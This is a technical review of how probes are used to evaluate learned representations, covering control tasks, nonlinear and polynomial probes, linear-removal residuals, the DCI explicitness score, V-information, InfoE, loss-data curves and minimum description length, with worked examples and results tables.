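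High selectivity is ambiguous too. The second ELMo layer is more selective only because accuracy fell further on the random tags than on the real ones, yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. More seriously, two tests in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) pointed to opposite conclusions about its prompt-based probe. In one, the probe was the least selective in the comparison. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Because of this conflict, the study questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. A probe that learned the labels without help from the representation should succeed whatever representation it receives.

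A control task is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly when researchers transplant them. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 in area under the ROC curve with Llama 3.1 and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5.

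The shortcut in Hewitt and Liang's control, memorising words that appear in both training and testing, is less of a concern for MPI3D. MPI3D has exactly one image for each combination of factor values, so every test image shows a new combination, and a probe must learn a rule that generalises to succeed. For image codes, the larger worry is that a strong probe may learn to do what the encoder was supposed to do.

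### Raw pixels as the limiting case

By the data-processing inequality, a code z cannot hold more information about a factor c than the image x it was computed from: I(z; c) ≤ I(x; c). Pimentel and colleagues use this inequality to prove that the vectors of the language model BERT cannot provide more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence does. They provide exactly as much under the mild assumption that different words in context never have exactly the same vector.

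If every setting of the factors produces a different image, an unlimited probe could predict all the factors perfectly from the pixels, and no encoder could improve on that score. Such a probe could therefore show that an encoder had discarded information, but not that it had made the information more useful.

Practical probes already come close to this limit. Eastwood and colleagues' nonlinear probes predicted the MPI3D factors almost perfectly from raw pixels. A learned code could hardly score better, so these scores alone would give a researcher little reason to train an encoder.

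Pimentel and colleagues concede that probing for linguistic properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and write that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. To put a probe's result in context, they propose computing a simpler representation from the original, estimating the information in each, and calling the difference the gain. In their experiments, the simpler representation keeps only the word's identity and discards its sentence.

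For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, BERT gave higher estimates in every language analysed, but by at most 12%. The estimated gain can be negative because it subtracts one imperfect bound from another, although the true gain cannot be, since processing a representation can only remove information.

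This method can show what context adds to a word, but it does not work with pixels as the simpler baseline. The code is computed from the pixels, so it cannot contain more information about a factor than they do. Showing that an encoder helped requires limiting the probe or measuring the effort needed to extract the factor. Loss-capacity curves, predictive V-information and the description lengths in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) are ways to do this.

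### When a stronger probe changes the result

Trained models contain features that a single direction cannot represent. Lee and colleagues give as examples days of the week and months of the year, which form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers, which form spirals in several other language models. As with the angle code, a linear probe may recover only part of such a feature.

In *LatentVerse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested what a stronger probe adds by simulating representations with 5,000 samples, 64 features and ten classes, and varying how the classes depended on the features. When the classes were linearly separable, a linear probe was 100% accurate. When the classes depended on nonlinear interactions, the linear probe's accuracy was 11.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while a five-layer neural network reached 43.9%. When the features carried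 no useful information about the classes, every probe stayed near chance.

A researcher with only the linear scores could not have distinguished interactions from missing information. But 43.9% is only a lower bound on what is possible, and we can't tell how much of the rest was missing from the features and how much the network failed to learn from 5,000 samples. Because the test used simulated features, it shows what the method can detect but not how often trained encoders store factors this way.

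Lee and Kondor compared linear probes with quadratic ones, which can also use squares and products of the code's dimensions. They first hid two independent binary variables in 64 dimensions and tested whether each probe could tell if the two were equal. The linear probe's balanced accuracy was 0.501, and the quadratic probe's was 1.000.

Lee and Kondor then studied three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, and tested whether a subject and a verb agreed in number. If singular is −1 and plural is +1, the product is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't. They trained 30 linear probes for various grammatical properties on individual words, then trained a second model on the 60 scores from each pair of words.

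| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The scores are areas under the ROC curve. The last column is for a model that multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and adds a linear part. The full quadratic model can represent everything this smaller model can, yet it did worse on unseen pairs. The quadratic model has 1,891 coefficients for 60 inputs, and its training scores were at least 0.995, so it had overfitted. Pimentel and colleagues judge probes by performance rather than size, so their rule would select the smaller probe here.

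The result is narrower than it may appear. The researchers chose agreement because it is a product by construction, and they paired words from different sentences. The models may well store each word's number linearly, in which case the nonlinear step is needed only to compare the two. Linear and bilinear models fitted directly to the hidden states did 20 to 32 points worse than the single product. Much of the success therefore depended on the linear probes that came first.

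### Testing whether the linear readout caused a failure

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can train a nonlinear probe on the same frozen codes. If the new probe succeeds on unseen data, the codes contained the information and the linear probe failed to extract it. If the new probe also fails, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too weak or have too few training examples. Running the same probe on an input known to contain the information helps to distinguish these explanations.

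In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a tropical cyclone's minimum central pressure from satellite images encoded by frozen vision models. The probes did worse on intense storms, with pressures below 980 hectopascals, than on moderate ones, although the researchers had balanced the two groups. To find out whether the probes' linearity was the reason, they tried two nonlinear probes on DINOv3-base, the model with the best linear results.

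A two-layer neural network had an average error of 0.382 standard deviations of pressure on moderate storms and 0.473 on intense ones. A small transformer had errors of 0.284 and 0.503. These more flexible readouts did not remove the gap in error between moderate and intense storms, which was more than twice as large with the transformer as with the two-layer network.

The researchers also trained an image network from scratch on the pixels. Its average error on intense storms was about 0.4, so the images contain usable information about pressure even in this range. Together, the results suggest that DINOv3's code loses some of that information or makes it very hard to recover. The evidence for a loss is moderate, because 0.4 is not far below 0.473 and the paper scales the two errors by differently defined standard deviations. There is stronger evidence that the difficulty is not just an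 artefact of linear probing, because two quite different nonlinear probes had it too.

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, found that the answer can differ between layers of one model. They trained a probe to identify the spatial relation in captions they wrote, such as "A cup is on a table", using the vector at the end of the text in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They then tested the probe on copies of the captions with the relation changed, for example from "on" to "beneath". The score is the share of new relations it identified minus the share expected from guessing among 16 relations.

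| Input to the probe | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| CLIP, layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| CLIP, layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

At layer 2, the linear probe missed most of what the nonlinear probe could recover. At layers 10 and 12, the choice of probe made little difference. Garg and Shani conclude that the end-of-text vector loses the relation in the late layers rather than encoding it nonlinearly.

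In the last row, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe on word counts, even though these list how often each word occurs in a caption and so include the relation word itself. Such a network can represent a linear rule, so its lower score must come from training, probably because it had only 1,196 captions to learn from. It could have missed some information at layer 12 for the same reason. But it scored 0.218 on word counts, so it could have scored well above 0.086 on the late vector if the late vector had encoded the relation in an equally simple form.

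A separate result supports the conclusion about the late layers. Garg and Shani applied a linear probe to the layer 12 vectors of the relation word, and it scored 0.930, almost the maximum of 0.938. Layer 12 therefore keeps the information at the word's own position, but most of it does not reach the vector that represents the whole caption.

### Boosted trees and what linear removal leaves behind

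Nonlinear probes can cause a different problem when a researcher removes a factor from the code and measures what remains. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied ten neural networks that predict molecular properties. Their codes reflect both a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains and in what proportions) and its geometry (how the atoms are arranged). Steier wanted to measure the geometric information separately.

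The method describes each molecule's composition by the proportions of five elements and the total number of atoms. A linear regression predicts each code dimension from these six numbers, and subtracting the predictions leaves a residual. Steier then trained probes on the residual. As a check, Steier used the probes to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, so their R² should have been about 0 if the subtraction had removed all information about composition.

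Ridge regression on the residuals had an R² of −0.003 or −0.002 for all six networks in this comparison, while gradient boosted trees had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95. Steier calls the tree scores inflated and recommends linear probes for such residuals.

The ridge result follows from the method. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element proportions. Linear regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with each of its inputs on the training data, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. A linear probe trained on the residual therefore cannot find a linear relationship to average atomic mass in that data, whatever the network has encoded.

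The residual can still determine the factor completely. Suppose a factor z is uniform between −1 and 1 and the code is (z², z³). Regressing each dimension on z and subtracting the prediction leaves

r₁ = z² − 1/3 and r₂ = z³ − 0.6z.

Both r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated with z, so a linear probe has an R² of 0. But r₁ gives the size of z, and once the size is known, the sign of r₂ gives the sign of z, except at z = 0 and the two other points where r₂ is zero. A decision tree with enough splits can use both to predict z almost perfectly.

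The trees' success therefore shows that the residuals still contained information about composition. Steier also attributes the result to nonlinear functions of composition that the linear step leaves behind. The trees' success does not show that they can create a signal from nothing, because no probe can reliably predict new cases from an input that is independent of the target. It also does not show that trees exaggerate the information in an ordinary code with nothing removed. "Inflated" is a good description of the scores only if the reader treats them as a measure of geometry.

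The experiment also does not show how the trees used the signal. Of the 2,000 molecules, 1,931 shared their chemical formula with at least one other, so with random cross-validation, most test molecules would have had the same formula, and thus the same average mass, as a molecule in the training data. The trees may have identified formulas and returned memorised masses, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes identified words and returned memorised tags. Keeping all molecules with the same formula in the same fold would test this. Even identifying a formula requires some information about composition in the residual, so the removal was incomplete either way.

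Steier's recommendation makes sense for measuring linearly accessible geometric information, since a tree's score would mix it with leftover information about composition. But a linear score near zero doesn't prove that a factor is gone, because a linear probe also scores near zero when a copy of the factor is hidden in an exclusive-or.

Another of Steier's tests avoids the removal problem by comparing isomers, which are molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms. A linear classifier received the difference between two isomers' codes and predicted which had the larger HOMO-LUMO gap, an electronic property. With the best network, it was right for 94.6% of pairs. Because isomers have the same composition, even a nonlinear probe could not use composition to predict which has the larger gap.

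### Polynomials, trees and changes of coordinates

Lee and Kondor require a family of probes to be stable under changes of coordinates. Their argument considers two language models that give identical output scores for every input. If both compute these scores with a linear final layer, then under mild conditions their last hidden states differ only by an invertible affine map, c′ = Ac + b. A stable family of probes can make the same predictions from either model's states.

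Their theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns families in which every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions. It leaves only two kinds of family: the polynomials up to some degree, and the family that contains only the zero function.

A one-dimensional code c shows why a finite family of other functions is not enough once the code can be shifted and stretched. If the family contains sin c, shifting the code gives sin(c + b), which is a weighted sum of sin c and cos c, so those two functions are enough for every shift. But stretching the code gives sin 2c, sin 3c and so on, and no finite set of functions can produce all of these as weighted sums. Exponentials fail for the same reason. Polynomials work under both changes if the family includes the lower degrees, which are needed because shifting c² gives c² + 2bc + b².

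The family also has to include every term of a given degree. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the product c₁c₂ into half the difference of two squares, which a probe restricted to products of different coordinates can't represent. Lee and Kondor tested this with a 64-dimensional code and 20 random affine maps. After each map, they could convert a full quadratic probe to the new coordinates with almost no change in its predictions. But a probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the old coordinates fell to an average R² of −18.3.

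Some stable probes fall outside the theorem. A neural network whose first layer can take any weights can absorb an affine map into that layer, so the family of such networks is stable. The theorem doesn't cover this family because adding two networks generally requires a wider one, so the family is not a linear space. The motivation from identical outputs applies only when the final layer is linear. A VAE's decoder is nonlinear, so two VAEs could produce the same images from codes related by a nonlinear map.

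Stability also does not guarantee that a low-degree polynomial will recover the information. The R² values below were calculated from the formulas for four of the codes on which linear probes failed earlier.

| Code | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four relabelled values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle stored as cosine and sine | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
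| Fifteenth power | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

A quadratic probe solves the exclusive-or but does no better than a linear probe on the fifteenth power or the relabelled values. Higher-degree probes help more but need more coefficients. On a ten-dimensional code, a quadratic probe needs 66 coefficients and a cubic probe needs 286, which is practical for most disentanglement benchmarks. On a 512-dimensional code, a quadratic probe needs 131,841.

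Decision trees have almost the opposite strengths. Each split compares one dimension with a threshold, so only the order of the values matters. Taking the fifteenth power preserves that order, so a tree does as well on the new code as on the original factor. But unlike a linear classifier, a tree can lose accuracy when the code is rotated. Suppose the task is to tell whether one of two independent Gaussian factors is positive. If the factor has its own dimension, a single split at zero is always right. After a 45-degree rotation, the same split is right only 75% of the time, and the tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small steps.

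A tree-based informativeness score can therefore be higher for codes that align factors with dimensions, even when other codes contain just as much information. The effect shrinks with more data and more splits, and Zhang and Sugiyama's boosted trees scored 1.00 even on a rotated code. It matters most with shallow trees or few examples, including when boosted trees are the downstream model.

A decision tree is suitable for testing whether each dimension is a monotonic function of one factor, because monotonic transformations don't affect its splits. It is less suitable for testing whether a code recovers the factors up to a linear mixture, because it may penalise a code that does so perfectly.

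## Scoring how much effort it takes to read a factor

A single probe score describes a code at one level of probe capacity. Training increasingly powerful probes on the same code shows how well the best probe predicts a factor and how close the weaker ones come. Other methods measure effort by the number of training examples a probe needs, or by comparing distances without training a probe.

### The loss-capacity curve

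Eastwood and colleagues added two scores, explicitness (E) and size (S), to the existing disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores. To compute E for a factor, they train probes with capacities κ₁ to κ_T and plot each probe's loss on test images against its capacity. E depends on the shape of the whole curve, whereas Ridgeway and Mozer's earlier explicitness score is the informativeness of a linear probe.

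Suppose the capacities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe with capacity 0 is linear. Always guessing the average gives a loss of 1, and the best possible loss is 0. Two codes have these losses:

| Capacity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Informativeness is one minus the lowest loss on the curve, which makes it 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. Explicitness depends on the area between the curve and the code's own lowest loss, ℓ_min, up to the capacity at which the code reaches it:

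Area = Σₜ [½(ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ) − ℓ_min] × (κₜ − κₜ₋₁)

E = 1 − Area / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

ℓ_base is the loss from guessing and ℓ_best is the best possible loss. For code A, the area is (0.45 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.45. The denominator is ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so E = 1 − 0.45/1.5 = 0.7. Code B reaches its lowest loss with the linear probe, so its area is 0 and E = 1.

B therefore ranks higher with a linear probe, where its loss is 0.3 against 0.6 for A, but A ranks higher with a strong probe. The pair of scores shows both results. A code gets E = 0 if its loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to zero. If the loss stays at 1 until the last probe and then drops to 0, E is −0.67.

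The formula measures each code against its own best result, so a code can get a higher E by containing less information. A code C with a loss of 0.6 at every capacity is never better than A and is worse at three of the four capacities, yet its E is 1. A constant code, which contains no information, has E = 1 and I = 0. An encoder could therefore raise E by discarding the information that only a strong probe can read, so E is meaningful only alongside I.

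Measuring the area down to the best possible loss instead would avoid this. It gives 0.75 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.8 for C, where lower is better. But that single number would again mix how much a code contains with how easily a probe can read it, and Eastwood and colleagues wanted to separate the two.

### Explicitness of real and synthetic codes

Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores on MPI3D with the three kinds of probe they used for disentanglement: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), random Fourier features (RFF) and random forests.

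| Code | I, MLP | E, MLP | E, RFF | E, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors with added noise | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear mixture of the factors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The noisy factors behave like code B. They do well with the weakest probes, but noise limits what any probe can recover, and the other codes overtake them as probe capacity grows.

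The linear mixture shows how much "easy to read" depends on the probe. The smallest MLP is a linear probe, so it can undo the mixture directly. A forest has to approximate the same weighted sum with many splits on single dimensions, so E falls to 0.72, and to 0.78 on Cars3D. Eastwood and colleagues accept this dependence. They ran their experiments with several kinds of probe because, as they point out, different later uses lead to different definitions of easy-to-use information.

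The VAE and the β-VAE have similar explicitness, although the β-VAE separates the factors much better. Explicitness therefore measures something that D and C do not. Eastwood and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with performance on later tasks.

The results for raw pixels are harder to explain. With MLP probes, the pixels have an E of 0.82, higher than either VAE, as if the encoders had made the factors harder to read. With RFF probes, the order reverses, with the pixels scoring 0.44 and the VAE 0.69.

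### Larger codes and the measurement of capacity

The number of code dimensions is part of the explanation. Eastwood and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, with codes of five sizes. They scored the codes with MLP probes and reported S, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions.

| Code dimensions | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
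| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

As the code grows from 10 to 500 dimensions, informativeness barely changes, but explicitness rises from 0.72 to 0.93. The gain comes mostly from the linear probe at the start of each curve, whose loss is much lower on the larger codes. Eastwood and colleagues call this unsurprising, since a linear probe has more parameters when its input is larger.

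A larger code helps someone who plans to use a linear model, because it provides more ready-made functions of the image to add up. But a linear probe can also do well on a sufficiently large set of random features, so high explicitness in a large code is weak evidence that training has organised the factors. The size score shows readers when a code is large, but it does not correct the explicitness score for size.

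The capacity axis hides the difference between small and large codes. According to Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *On the DCI Framework for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, a poster on an earlier version of the work, the capacity of an MLP is

log(number of parameters − parameters of the linear probe + 1).

Every linear probe therefore has capacity 0 on this axis, however many parameters it has. To predict a continuous factor, a linear probe has 11 parameters on a ten-dimensional code and 12,289 on a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels.

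The next point on the curve also shifts. It comes from the smallest network with hidden layers, which has two of them with 14 units each. The formula gives this network a capacity of about 5.9 on the ten-dimensional code and about 12.0 on the pixels, because most of its weights connect the input to the first layer. The first interval of the curve is therefore twice as wide for the pixels, and nobody has measured a loss inside it. The wider interval increases the area under the curve and lowers E, while the stronger linear probe raises E. The published score for the pixels combines the two effects.

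E also depends on the scale used to measure capacity. Suppose code A's four probes have 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 parameters. On a logarithmic scale, their capacities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and E is 0.7 as before. If capacity is the raw parameter count, the same losses give E = 0.98, because the early improvement covers only a small part of the axis.

Eastwood and colleagues compared logarithmic and linear capacity scales on MPI3D and Cars3D and found essentially the same ranking of codes under both, except for raw pixels with MLP probes. Rankings of small codes therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of scale, but a value of E means little unless the paper also gives the range and scale of capacities. Forests have a more natural measure of capacity, maximum tree depth, which ranged from 1 to 32 for every code.

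The amount of training data also affects the curves. When Eastwood and colleagues trained MLP probes on between 100 and 10,000 images, the gaps between small and large codes, and between learned and synthetic ones, shrank as the data grew. Some of the apparent difficulty of a code may therefore come from a shortage of examples. With very few examples, a code can also look easier to read than it is. If the larger probes overfit, the lowest loss comes at a low capacity, and E goes up although the code is the same.

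### What perfect scores prove

Together, D, C, I and E can show which kind of distortion separates a code from the true factors. Researchers who study identifiability ask when a learned code must equal the factors, apart from certain harmless changes. Eastwood and colleagues connected the scores to this question for codes with as many dimensions as factors.

Their argument starts with the factor-code matrix. If D = 1, each row has at most one nonzero entry, and if C = 1, each column has exactly one. Each column also sums to 1, so when D and C are both 1, the matrix pairs every factor with its own dimension.

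Now suppose a linear probe predicts every factor perfectly and its importances are the absolute weights. Each factor is then a multiple of one code dimension. Both have variance one, so the multiplier must be 1 or −1. The code is therefore the list of factors in some order, possibly with some signs flipped.

With a nonlinear probe, the same pairing gives the weaker result that each dimension is some invertible function of one factor. SAGE importances do not guarantee this result, because a dimension that the probe uses can have zero importance.

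Explicitness identifies a case that the original three scores could not distinguish. If the smallest probe is linear and I = E = 1, the linear probe predicts every factor perfectly, so z = Wᵀc for some matrix W. If the code also has as many dimensions as there are factors, W is invertible and the code is a linear mixture of the factors.

| Scores that equal 1 | How the code may still differ from the factors | Example |
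|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | Order and signs | The factors themselves |
| D, C and I | Each factor may also follow its own invertible curve | Fifteenth powers of the factors |
| I and E | Any invertible linear mixture | The 45-degree rotation |

The condition on the number of dimensions is needed because a code such as (z₁, z₂, z₁³) lets a linear probe predict both factors perfectly, even though its last dimension is not a linear function of them. The results also require scores of exactly 1, so they give no bound on how far a code with scores of 0.95 can be from the factors. The lowest score may still suggest what kind of distortion to look for.

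### Information that a given family of probes can use

The loss-capacity curve treats information and effort as two quantities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead put the limits of the probe into the definition of information. They choose a set V of allowed probes, each of which returns a probability distribution over the factor's values. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the code is the lowest average loss any of these probes can reach:

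H_V(z | c) = inf E[−log f[c](z)], over all probes f in V.

H_V(z | ∅) is the same quantity when the probe receives no code. The predictive V-information is the difference,

I_V(c → z) = H_V(z | ∅) − H_V(z | c).

Xu and colleagues require that a probe can always ignore its input and make the same prediction it would make without that input. This ensures that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when the code and the factor are independent.

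In the earlier example, an object's size is stored as the exclusive-or of two bits. The size has an entropy of 1 bit, and the loss of a logistic regression on the two bits is never below 1 bit, so the V-information is 0 if V contains only logistic regressions. If the encoder adds the product of the bits as a third dimension, logistic regression can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the V-information becomes 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

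Computation can therefore create usable information, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the plans they describe, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could read them. For an ordinary reader, the usable information is close to zero until someone decrypts them. The same reasoning explains why an encoder can be useful even though its code can't have more mutual information with the factors than the raw pixels do.

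Two choices of V give familiar measures. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of variance ½, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves

I_V(c → z) = Var(z) − (1 − R²)Var(z) = R² × Var(z).

A linear R² therefore measures exactly what linear probes can use, but only incompletely measures what the code contains. Pimentel and colleagues treat a weak probe's result as a loose lower bound on mutual information, whereas in Xu and colleagues' framework the best result within the probe family is itself the quantity of interest.

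If the loss is cross-entropy and each step allows a larger set of probes, the loss-capacity curve plots H_V(z | c) against the size of V. V-information describes one point on that curve, whereas E summarises its shape.

Xu and colleagues also proved that a sample can provide a reliable estimate if V is simple enough. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables, by contrast, is hard to estimate. Their guarantee is loose in practice. For a linear family with codes and factors of length at most 1, 10,000 examples give an error bound of 0.32 nats at 90% confidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the quantity being estimated is at most 0.5 nats. Reducing the bound to 0.05 nats would require about 400,000 examples. Actual errors can be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

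*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the idea by measuring the usable information a representation adds beyond a baseline. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single examples. This version can give a negative value, which means the model would have predicted that example better by ignoring the input.

### The InfoE score is a linear probe score

V-information came into the evaluation of disentanglement through Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. They proposed three scores based on information theory, called InfoM, InfoE and InfoC, for modularity, explicitness and compactness. InfoE is the average, over all factors, of

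I_V(c → z) / H_V(z | ∅),

the share of a factor's uncertainty that the chosen probes can remove.

The formula does not specify V, and Hsu and colleagues chose linear models. They use logistic regression for discrete factors and linear regression for continuous ones, both without regularization, and calculate the loss on the same samples they use for fitting. For a continuous factor, they equate the result with R². The two are equal only if we drop a constant from the denominator. With a factor of variance one and the Gaussian family above, keeping the constant would give 0.64 × R².

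InfoE is therefore informativeness with a linear probe, under the name of explicitness. It fails wherever such a probe fails, including on the fifteenth power and the exclusive-or. Unlike E, it cannot distinguish missing information from information that a stronger probe would find. Scoring on the same samples used to fit the probe inflated InfoE very little in the experiments, which used 10,000 samples and codes with only twice as many dimensions as factors, but the inflation would be larger for codes with hundreds of dimensions.

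Hsu and colleagues' results show that the choice of family matters. Their method, QLAE, is an autoencoder that rounds each code dimension to one of ten learned values. On MPI3D they compared it with five other autoencoders, using both InfoE and informativeness measured with a random forest. QLAE ranked first with the forest, at 0.85, but fourth with InfoE, at 0.63. A plain autoencoder scored 0.83 with the forest and 0.72 with InfoE.

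QLAE's design may explain the gap. Each dimension has ten values, so a factor with 40 values, such as a joint angle, needs several dimensions, and nothing forces the combinations of their values to follow the order of the angles. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

On Shapes3D the gap went the other way for the plain autoencoder, with 0.98 for InfoE and 0.82 for the forest. The two scores use different scales, so their difference is only a rough guide, but forests do have trouble with codes that mix factors across dimensions, and they don't include all linear models as special cases. Measuring what nonlinearity adds requires nested model families, such as polynomials of increasing degree or networks with a direct linear connection from code to output.

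Across all their results, InfoE and the forest's informativeness had a rank correlation of 0.77. The two scores show similar broad differences between models but can differ on which of several good models is best. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) later used the three scores alongside DCI in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* and described them as the most up-to-date metric. In such papers, InfoE and DCI's informativeness may come from probes of very different capacity, which matters when comparing them.

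### Counting training examples

Besides capacity, effort can be measured by the amount of labelled data a probe needs. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's expected loss on new data, L(n), against the number of training examples, n. They show that several existing measures can be derived from this "loss-data curve". Validation loss is the height of the curve at the size of the available dataset. With a sufficiently expressive probe, the height at unlimited data determines the mutual information. Description length, discussed below, is the area under the curve up to n.

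All of these, apart from mutual information, depend on how many examples the researcher happens to have. Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss ε and ask what it costs to reach it. Their two measures are

- ε sample complexity, the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε;
- surplus description length, the sum over n of the amounts by which L(n) exceeds ε.

If the losses after one to five examples are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is 0.2, the sample complexity is 4 and the surplus is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. Further examples change neither number, as long as more data never makes the probe worse.

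A constructed example shows why dataset size matters. Each input is a string of d bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw string.

With d = 20 and α = 0.1, the noisy label allows 90% accuracy from the start and never more. The raw string gives about 50% accuracy after ten examples, but after 30 a probe that solves the equations by Gaussian elimination recovers the hidden subset with probability above 99.9%. A researcher would therefore choose the noisy label with ten examples and the raw string with 30. A linear probe would never predict the factor accurately from the raw string, so the loss-data curve depends on the learning method as much as on the representation.

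The same reversal occurred with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Representation | Loss, 60 examples | Loss, 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
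| VAE | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 | More than 1,705 |

The VAE code was the best of the three representations with 60 examples and the worst with 31,936. It never reached the target, so the new measures give only a lower bound for it. With 60 examples, they give only lower bounds for all three, so a researcher can tell that there is not yet enough data to settle the comparison.

The VAE resembles code B in the earlier example, but the horizontal axis is different, and a probe with low capacity may still need a lot of data. For example, a linear probe on 12,288 pixels has the lowest capacity on Eastwood and colleagues' scale, but fitting its thousands of weights can take many examples. The loss-data curve is therefore more useful to someone with few labels, while the loss-capacity curve is more useful to someone who must run a very simple model.

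Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the probing algorithm and its settings. The measures also depend on the target loss, ε, and both are infinite if ε is lower than the representation allows. For benchmarks, the researchers suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε, which guarantees that ε can be reached from at least the raw data.

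### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov combined the quality of a probe and the effort of finding it into one number, measured in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the codes, but only Alice has the factor values, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because values it predicts as likely take fewer bits to send, but Bob also needs the probe to decode them.

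One solution, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ values without using any probe, at log₂K bits each for a factor with K values. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

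where pᵢ is the probe trained on the data up to the end of block i. Suppose Alice has to send the object's shape for 1,000 MPI3D images. Without a probe, this takes 2,585 bits. If the first 100 shapes, which cost 258 bits, are enough to train a probe with a loss of 0.5 bits per image, the other 900 cost 450 bits, and the total is 708. A code from which a probe learns slowly gives a longer message, even if the final accuracy is the same.

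The other solution, the variational code, charges for the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over the probe's weights, and training finds a distribution β that minimises

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | cᵢ)].

The first term measures, in bits, how far the trained weights depart from the agreed distribution. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the factor values given the probe. Weights that need little precision take few bits to encode, so training tends to produce simple probes and can remove unnecessary units.

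Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task, which compares real part-of-speech tags with tags assigned to words at random. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
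| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

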